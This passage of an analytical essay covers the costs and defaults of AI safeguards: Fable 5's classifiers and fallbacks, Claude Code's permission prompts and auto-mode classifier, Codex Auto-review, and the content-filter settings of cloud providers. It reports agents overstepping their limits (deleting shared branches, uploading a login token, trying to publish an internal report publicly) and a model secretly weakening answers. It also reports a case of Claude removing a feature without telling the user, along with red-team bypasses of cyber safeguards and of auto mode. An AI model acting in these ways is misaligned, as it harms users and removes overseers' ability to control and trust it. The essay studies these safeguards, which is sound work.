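| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the table, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent.

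Refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, in the table where Cunningham and colleagues report the same measure for each system. Two of the intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one. Anthropic announced an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, by comparing two different measures. The 0.38 was the difference in refusal rates between a protected and an unprotected model in a sample of conversations, while the 0.05 is the share of all queries that the new system flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

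OpenAI also screens in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a quick filter for high-risk topics such as biology, followed by a classifier that uses more compute to check whatever the filter picks out. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A topic filter probably misses less, because it is easier to recognise a question about biology than a dangerous one. But it sends every student's biology homework to the second classifier, so it saves less compute on a service with many students and doctors. In both systems, a student whose question passes the second check is not told about the check.

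### Fable 5's wide margin

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. A small group of vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

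Anthropic made Fable 5 safe enough for general release mainly by adding classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The user still gets an answer, so they lose less from a fallback than from a refusal, and someone with an easy question may lose nothing.

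Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much wider than for any earlier model. Most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough, partly because it worried about well-funded groups using the model for dangerous research. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the safeguards.

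Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions included a fallback. January's 0.05 percent is the share of individual queries blocked, so comparing the two requires an assumption about session length. If a session has 20 queries, each with the same independent chance of a block, a session rate of 5 percent corresponds to about 0.26 percent of queries. On these assumptions, Fable 5 blocked queries at most about five times as often as the January system.

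Complaints began within hours. Anthropic had promoted the model at launch as a tool for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

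Most of the anger was about hidden limits on Fable 5. If someone asked for help developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems that train them, the model would deliberately give a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic had mentioned this only in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document, and estimated that it would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. It argued that the limits avoided speeding up the people most willing to break its terms of use. Anthropic may have hidden the limits because a visible block would have prompted those people to rephrase the request or switch to another model.

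The 0.03 percent figure understates the harm. Researchers cannot tell whether a poor answer from Fable 5 is an ordinary mistake or was deliberately weakened, so they have to doubt the good answers too. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in secret. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. The policy expert Dean Ball thought the restriction would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Critics had better grounds to suspect a commercial motive here than with the biology classifier, which only loses Anthropic customers, because hindering AI development also holds back its competitors.

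By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the limits visible. It apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### The export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that the order barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

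Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon report revealed nothing especially dangerous. The company found that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one attack demonstration in the report. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

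By Anthropic's account, the new classifier removed little risk. The company had hardly any reason to add it based on the probability of an attack and the damage it would do. But the order had taken its best model off the market, and Anthropic might have lost far more sales by leaving the safeguards unchanged than by annoying some programmers. The EU's fines for insecure devices work in a similar way, although router makers had years to prepare for them and Anthropic responded in less than three weeks.

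After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block. The list includes ransomware and other clearly criminal uses, but also penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems. An honest tester and a criminal may send the same request, and nothing in it reliably shows a classifier who has permission. Anthropic said it would block this work until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. As part of the safety margin, it also blocked a large fraction of lower-risk requests, such as some searches for software flaws that other models can already find.

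### How Anthropic narrowed the blocks

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, so a professional virologist may have noticed almost no improvement.

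Linux's maintainers narrowed STIBP, the Spectre protection, about two weeks after Torvalds complained. Anthropic took two months to replace its biology block, even though it knew from the start that the block was too broad. Linux's developers could limit STIBP to the programs that needed it, whereas Anthropic had to train a classifier to make a difficult distinction and then check that the new version still caught dangerous requests.

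Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The classifiers had become more accurate, but Anthropic had also started allowing the model to search for software flaws. Part of the reduction therefore came from allowing requests that the company had previously meant to block.

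The same announcement includes a rare measurement of how much the remaining safeguards reduced the model's ability. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model scored 55.8 percent as Fable 5.1 and 60.9 percent as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a much smaller gap for the next version, released in November, which scored 74.6 percent as Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent as Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific work. Because the tests differ, the smaller gap does not show that the safeguards had less effect on ability than before.

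Meanwhile, Anthropic extended the classifiers to more of its models. Opus 5 had no Fable-style biology block because it was less capable at long research tasks. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was better at biology, so it has classifiers for biology and AI development similar to Fable's, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A biologist who had avoided Fable's fallbacks by using Opus 5 would encounter fallbacks again after upgrading.

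The hidden limits from June also continued to hurt Anthropic's reputation. In late November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging AI research, and some shared screenshots of the old Fable 5 safety document. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not weaken answers about AI research while the model is in use, though it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. He thought some of the reports described "overcaution", in which Claude keeps following too strictly the rules it made for itself during a long task. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes one such case, in which Claude appears to have removed a feature from a customer's product without reporting it. The spokesperson's explanation may well be right, but users who remember June have less reason to accept it.

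### Who pays for a fallback

The average fallback rate across all sessions doesn't show how unevenly fallbacks affect users. Suppose 2 percent of Fable's users are biologists, 80 percent of their sessions include a fallback, and nobody else's do. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the overall rate is 1.6 percent, below the 5 percent Anthropic reported at launch, but the biologists would lose most of what they wanted from the model. An exploit mitigation that slows every program by 2 percent affects users much more evenly.

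The classifiers can also cost customers money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some requests even if it blocks them before the model has written anything. It does this in biology, distillation and AI development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a drug company that submitted 100,000 tokens of research papers could pay $1 and get no answer. If the request then falls back to Opus, Anthropic charges separately for the Opus answer. The classifiers also check files and search results, so something the user never typed can cause a block.

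Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to Opus when the classifier blocks a request, unless the user has turned this off, in which case the conversation pauses. Businesses that build on the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, their customers get no answer to a blocked request. Neither users nor businesses can turn off the classifier.

Business customers also objected at launch because Anthropic began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. This is a problem for a hospital or law firm that needs its data deleted immediately. By September, Anthropic was letting eligible customers use Fable without this retention while it developed a system to store the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

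Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained in June that such restrictions would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic agrees that its classifiers block valuable work. It argues that dangerous and useful biology are often hard to tell apart, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and that a single misuse could be catastrophic. Outsiders would suffer most of that harm, so a company that considered only its own losses would probably have blocked less.

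Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Even biologists were better off with the June launch than with that delay, because they could use Fable 5 for everything except biology and still use Opus for biology. But this argument gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts. By December 2026, professional biologists without special access had been waiting six months to use Fable for drug design, and Anthropic had given no date for ending the restriction.

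Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, or certain other Claude models with looser safeguards, through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic set up the life sciences programme with the US government, and it had only just enrolled its first participants in late August. At that time, Anthropic told other researchers in biology and chemistry that they would have to keep using Opus models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

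Verification can reduce false positives without opening the model to everyone, because it adds information that the classifier lacks about who is asking and why. It also makes customers prove that they are trustworthy. If an application takes 40 hours, that is 12 minutes per scientist for a drug company with 200 scientists, but a full working week for a researcher who works alone. A freelance security tester may have no organisation to apply through, and has to compete with firms that can use the stronger model.

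## Permission prompts in coding agents

The classifiers on Fable 5 check what people ask a model to do. Coding agents, AI systems that run commands and edit files on a user's computer, also need a check on their actions, because an agent can delete the wrong files or publish a password while working on a harmless task. The simplest check is to prompt the user to approve each action. This takes almost no computing power, but it takes up the user's attention. Anthropic's Claude Code relied on such prompts by default until August 2026, when the company began giving most of these decisions to a classifier because users were approving nearly everything. Microsoft had the same problem earlier with Windows Vista.

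### Windows Vista

Before Windows Vista, most Windows PCs had a single account with full administrator rights, so software makers assumed their programs could change anything on the computer. Vista ran programs with ordinary rights instead. When a program needed more, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, a feature named User Account Control (UAC) dimmed the screen and asked the user to allow or refuse the change.

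*User Account Control*, by the Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi, reports figures from customers who had agreed to share data. In Vista's first months, people saw a prompt in half of their sessions (from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours). They approved 89 percent of the prompts, and 91 percent after Vista's first service pack. In a lab study, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were approving out of habit.

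The prompts did change software, though. By August 2008, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered one had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149, and only a third of sessions included a prompt. Many software makers had changed their programs to work without administrator rights. Annoyed customers probably gave them a reason to, whether or not they read the prompts. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that the company refused to let users exempt their favourite programs because developers might then avoid fixing them.

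Windows itself still caused about 40 percent of the prompts. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes the new default for Windows 7, which let people change Windows settings without a prompt but warned them when another program tried to change the system. Users could go back to Vista's behaviour or turn the prompts off.

Microsoft tested Vista's prompt setting on one group of ordinary users and a quieter setting on another before choosing between them. According to Jon DeVaan's *Update on UAC*, people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15 percent of sessions with Vista's setting and about 4 percent with the quieter one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in how many computers in each group were infected with malware. This is some evidence that the extra prompts protected hardly anyone, though DeVaan did not publish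 the number of infections, so the test may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Critics objected that a malicious program could lower the UAC setting without triggering a prompt. Microsoft first defended the design, then added a confirmation prompt for changes to that setting, as CWmike reported on Slashdot in *Microsoft Caves, Will Change UAC In Windows 7*. Few people change the setting, so the extra prompt bothered almost nobody.

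### Herley's argument

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people who click through warnings are often right to ignore security advice, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. That averages six minutes per user per year, so advice that takes everyone more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does.

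Herley made the same calculation for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He put US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. Even at the minimum wage, three minutes a year spent learning to recognise fake web addresses is worth more than the 33 cents it could save. Banks also refunded most victims, so users' own losses could be close to zero. Under the private adoption condition, users therefore bear very little of the loss but make all of the effort to prevent it.

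False positives make this worse. Browsers warn people when a website's security certificate is faulty, but Herley could not find any user whom such a warning had saved from harm. Legitimate sites with badly maintained certificates triggered nearly all the warnings. He concluded that the people who write security advice treat users' time as if it had no value, not that certificates were useless.

The argument applies to coding agents too, but the losses can be much larger. Suppose a programmer whose time is worth $100 an hour gets 100 prompts a day, 220 days a year. Reading each one carefully for 30 seconds costs about $18,300 a year, while clicking "approve" after two seconds costs about $1,200. Careful reading is then worthwhile only if it prevents at least $17,100 more harm a year. That is unlikely for someone building a hobby website but quite possible for someone whose agent can reach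 a company's customer database. However, the employer and its customers would bear most of the loss from the database, so the programmer may still click without reading.

The users Herley described had years of experience with phishing and certificate warnings. Someone who started using a coding agent last month has little idea how often it attempts something destructive, and may click through the prompts without a sensible estimate of the risk.

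### Four ways to run Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several incidents inside the company. Agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. In each case the agent was trying to do its job and went further than the user wanted. Agents can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow hostile instructions planted in a web page or file (prompt injection).

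A user can limit these risks in several ways:

| Choice | How it works | Main burden on the user | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Claude asks before most edits, commands and network requests | Constant interruptions | The user approves something harmful |
| Sandbox | The operating system limits what commands can reach | Setting it up, and again for each new tool | Damage inside the permitted area |
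| Skip the checks | Almost everything runs immediately | None until something goes wrong | Nearly anything the user's account can do |
| Auto mode | A classifier reviews the riskier actions | Slight delay and occasional blocks | Harmful actions that the classifier allows |

People can combine a sandbox with the other choices. Skipping the checks resembles the Linux option that turns off all processor protections at once, because a user who skips them to avoid routine questions also loses the important ones. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code asks people who skip the checks to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does. Anthropic recommends skipping them only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access.

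Auto mode came out in March 2026 as a compromise. Claude can read files and edit the project it is working on without a check, since programmers can usually undo those edits. Most other actions go to a classifier. Like Anthropic's newer safety classifiers, it applies a quick filter, then a slower check to whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

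When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the decision and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false positive therefore disrupts the work much less than if it ended the task, which matters when the agent is working overnight. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that and asked the user what to do.

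### How people used the prompts

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who read every prompt carefully could also approve this many, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one request in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they do think about some questions. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

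What people did to avoid the prompts is better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. About 62 percent of users had bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of those using Claude Code in a terminal had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically, and many of the rules were broad enough to let almost any command through.

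A strict default therefore left many people with very little protection. Anthropic could have made the checks harder to switch off, but users might have clicked "approve" even faster or moved to a competitor's agent.

### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

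The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone. Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

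The testers' own files were not at risk, so by Herley's argument they had even less reason than ordinary users to read carefully. Someone working on a company's live systems would probably do better than 13.6 percent. The classifier's task may also have been easier than usual, because a clearly dangerous command that suddenly appears in a prompt is unlikely to look like something the user asked for. When an agent overreaches in practice, its action often looks like a reasonable next step.

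The classifier did worse on real cases of overreach. In Anthropic's March test, it missed about nine of 52 harmful actions from employees' sessions, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. Asking an agent to tidy up a code change, for example, does not give it permission to overwrite the change's history. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6 percent, but Anthropic accepted the full classifier's higher miss rate in exchange for far fewer false positives.

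Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

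This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

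Auto mode could also increase the total risk by letting agents do more. The classifier's miss rate is 17 percent, and the testers' figure for people is 86.4 percent. If these rates hold and dangerous attempts are equally common in both modes, an agent in auto mode would have to take roughly five times as many actions before more of the dangerous ones got through. An agent that works all night instead of waiting for its user's approval could conceivably take that many, though it would also get much more done.

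Anthropic contracted outside firms to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Claude models with the checks bypassed, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in August a researcher not working for Anthropic got past auto mode in 10 of 15 trials. The trials were few, but they show that a system can block every attack in a fixed set and still be vulnerable to others.

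Anthropic ran or commissioned all the studies that favour auto mode, and it earns more if customers leave its agents working for longer. But it also has a lot to lose if the classifier fails. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Bias alone is also unlikely to explain the gap in the tester study, since real users would have to be about six times as alert as the testers to match even the March result.

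Auto mode is very probably safer for people who approve prompts without reading them or who skip the checks, but nobody has shown that it is safer for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode might leave such a person worse off, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The change of default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers on 24 March 2026, and it was available to all users as an option by 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It remained opt-in for Enterprise customers, and for businesses that use Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, so that their administrators could review the change.

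That period lasted about six weeks. On 28 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default on every plan and provider for people using Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval. Administrators at other organisations can turn auto mode off for all their users.

The new default mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode and were still getting prompts, including the few who read them. Anyone who had already chosen a different default keeps it, though on the plans that changed in August, Claude Code asks them once whether they want to switch. Those who had set Claude Code to bypass every check would gain most from the new default, but they can decline it.

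On 7 August, Anthropic also stopped counting the classifier towards usage limits for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users. The classifier uses a small amount of extra computation for each action it reviews, so auto mode had used up slightly more of a user's limit than running with no checks. The change removed one reason for users who wanted fewer interruptions to choose no checks. Anthropic planned to do the same for its business customers within about a month. According to its November documentation, separate classifier calls still count towards those customers' usage, but no separate call is made when Anthropic's servers do the check as part of the normal request.

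Anthropic had a commercial reason to adopt auto mode even without the safety results, because it makes the product more useful than permission prompts do. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, although the most productive teams may simply have adopted it first. The classifier adds a small overhead compared with running no checks, but replacing manual approval probably saves users far more time than the classifier takes.

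### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on the sandbox. By default, the operating system confines Codex to the folder it is working in, and network access is off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex needs approval only to go beyond those limits. In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second AI agent decides on these requests instead of the user.

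*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review instead approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about three. Because only the 720 requests depended on the reviewer's judgement, its mistakes had fewer chances to cause harm than if it had checked every action.

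OpenAI had seen behaviour similar to what Anthropic saw. Users turned off all the limits, approved commands they did not understand, or wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python". In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overreach. Claude Code's classifier caught 83 percent in March, but Anthropic used real cases, so the figures do not show which is more accurate. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people can mislead Auto-review into approving harmful commands, and that it does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

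Trajectory Labs also tested Codex for Anthropic in July. The attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83 percent of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two thirds. Codex did worse than Claude Code overall. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the current rates could be different.

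The two companies also chose different defaults. As of May 2026, OpenAI still sent approval requests to the user unless someone turned on Auto-review. Someone who never opens the settings therefore gets a sandbox and occasional prompts from Codex, but a classifier and very few prompts from Claude Code. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an internal configuration that gives its own staff more protection than the default. It turns on Auto-review, requires the sandbox, and limits which websites the agent can reach. Ordinary customers can copy most of these settings, but they have to know about them and keep the list of permitted websites up to date, which is easier for a company with a security team than for a programmer working alone.

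## Safety settings that AI providers leave to their business customers

A programmer who loosens a coding agent's settings mostly puts their own or their employer's files at risk. But a deployer, a business that builds its product on another company's model, chooses the settings for everyone who uses the product, and those users rarely learn that a choice was made. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI sell access to hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, and offer filters for harmful content. Microsoft turns its filters on by default, Google leaves them off by default for its recent models, and OpenAI runs its filter only when a deployer requests it.

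### Three defaults

The filters on Microsoft's Azure cloud service rate each prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high in severity for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. By default they block anything rated medium or high, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Any customer can make them stricter or relax them to block only the high level. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off, and as of June 2026 only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme could apply. A small company that helps novelists write crime scenes can therefore relax the violence filter but probably not remove it. Microsoft previously required approval even to relax a filter to the high level, according to a support answer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s content management policy triggered wrongly*.

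Azure customers can turn some other filters on or off without approval. The filters for jailbreaks and known copyrighted text are on by default, but the filter for prompt injections in documents is off. To use it, customers have to format the documents in their prompts in a particular way, and this extra programming may be why Microsoft leaves it off by default.

In July 2024, Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of being harmful unless the deployer chose otherwise. By November 2025, it had ended this default for its newer stable models. Google's *Safety settings* now lists the adjustable filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models, and gives the models' "inherent safety" as the reason. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the same default for businesses that use Gemini through Google's cloud service. Deployers can switch the filters on without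 Google's permission.

OpenAI offers a separate moderation model, which scores text and images for harmful content. A deployer can request scores together with an answer, but OpenAI says the main model "still generates normally", and the deployer has to write the code that acts on a high score. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends using this tool or building a custom filter.

| Provider | Default for ordinary harmful content | What the deployer can do alone | What the provider controls |
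|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Blocks medium and high severity | Move the threshold | Permission to switch the main filters off |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and later | Adjustable filters off | Switch them on and set thresholds | Protections against severe harms |
| OpenAI | No moderation scores | Request scores and decide what to block | Checks for dangerous biology and chemistry |

Google's fixed protections cover child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to its *Understand and configure safety settings*. OpenAI has run its own checks since GPT-5. According to its *Safety checks*, a deployer whose account repeatedly sends high-risk requests will get errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, the deployer will lose access to the model, usually for seven days. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that the deployer attach an anonymous identifier to each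 user's requests so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business.

### Delay, wrong blocks and liability

OpenAI's moderation model is free, but using it can make a product feel slower. Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, and OpenAI sends the moderation scores only when the answer is complete. If an answer takes 12 seconds to write, the deployer can show unchecked text immediately or make the user wait 12 seconds. Azure can filter an answer while the chatbot is writing it, which shortens the wait.

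It is harder to estimate the harm from blocking legitimate content. Microsoft advises customers who have this problem to try another threshold and then contact support, but the advice includes no error rate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect. The moderation model scored 0.95 for sexual content but only 0.64 for threatening harassment. These figures come from 2024 tests and do not measure how many harmless requests from a deployer's own users the model would flag. A clinic that transcribes conversations about self-harm will have far more false positives than a shop that answers questions about deliveries.

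The provider's contract makes the business customer responsible for most of what happens in the customer's product. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what its users do. Microsoft makes customers responsible for ensuring that their applications follow its code of conduct. These terms divide responsibility between the two companies, but they do not determine how a court would rule if an injured user sued either of them.

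Copyright is an exception, because the providers take on some of the risk themselves. Microsoft promises to defend Azure customers against certain copyright claims over the model's output, but only if they meet the conditions in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. A customer with a general writing tool must keep both the copyrighted-text filter and the jailbreak filter set to block, test its product for copied material, and be able to prove that it did. OpenAI's *Service terms* withdraw similar cover from anyone who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. Google Cloud also covers such claims, provided the customer follows responsible AI practices.

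Suppose a writing tool has a 0.5 percent chance each year of facing a $2 million copyright claim. If its maker switches off the jailbreak filter and loses Microsoft's cover for such claims, it takes on an expected cost of $10,000 a year, even if a claim becomes no more likely. Switching off the filter saves money only if the filter's wrong blocks cost the maker more than that, even though jailbreaks may have little to do with copyright. The private contract thus creates a financial incentive similar to the EU's fines for makers of insecure devices.

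There seem to be no public figures on how often deployers change any of these settings. The nearest comparisons differ. Router makers hardly ever added stack cookies to existing firmware, while most Claude Code users had loosened their permission checks at some point. Deployers hear from customers when a filter wrongly blocks their requests, so many probably relax it. They have less reason to look for a filter that is off. If they rarely turn such filters on, Google's change of default removed the adjustable filters from most new products built on Gemini, but nobody outside Google can check.

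### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers a stricter optional setting for ChatGPT itself, called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations such as large companies and universities, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users and intends it for people who handle sensitive information and might be targets, such as executives and security teams.

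Lockdown Mode is meant to protect against prompt injection. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling ChatGPT to copy a user's private email into a web address and open that address, which would send the email to the attacker. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing cannot send anything to the attacker's site. It also disables agent mode and deep research, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that hidden instructions can still make an answer wrong, that data may leak through connected apps, and that the setting does not restrict Codex's network access.

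Like Apple's Lockdown Mode, the setting trades useful features for protection that few people need. People with personal accounts have to turn it on themselves, and they can turn it off for a single chat. In a managed workplace, an administrator can assign it to chosen staff. This protects an executive who has never heard of prompt injection if the administrator has correctly judged who is at risk.

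### Open-weight models

A hosted model's provider can insist on some protections because every request passes through its computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone can run it on their own machines. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) argues that the developer can therefore build in safety only during training, and that others can quickly undo it. Its example is the safeguards released with Meta's Llama 3.1, but the research it cites is from 2023, before that model came out. The general point still holds, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or run it without a filter that came with it.

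An honest deployer can still put a filter between an open-weight model and its users, but has to find, run and pay for it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, reports that developers often struggle to find filters with the behaviour, speed and performance they need. Some of the filters it compares, including two versions of Google's ShieldGemma, work only in English, so a deployer with Polish-speaking users has fewer to choose from.

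### Tsoy's model of who invests

Whether it matters that providers leave so much to deployers depends on how much safety the deployers will buy. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses this mathematically for one provider and several competing firms that build on its model. "Investment" here means collecting data and using it to train the model to behave more safely. The companies act in this order:

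1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, *n*.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, *k*.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, which determines prices.

At every step, each company anticipates what will follow. The firms bear all the losses from accidents, such as bad publicity or a fine after a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice. The provider can still charge more for a safer model because it saves the firms money.

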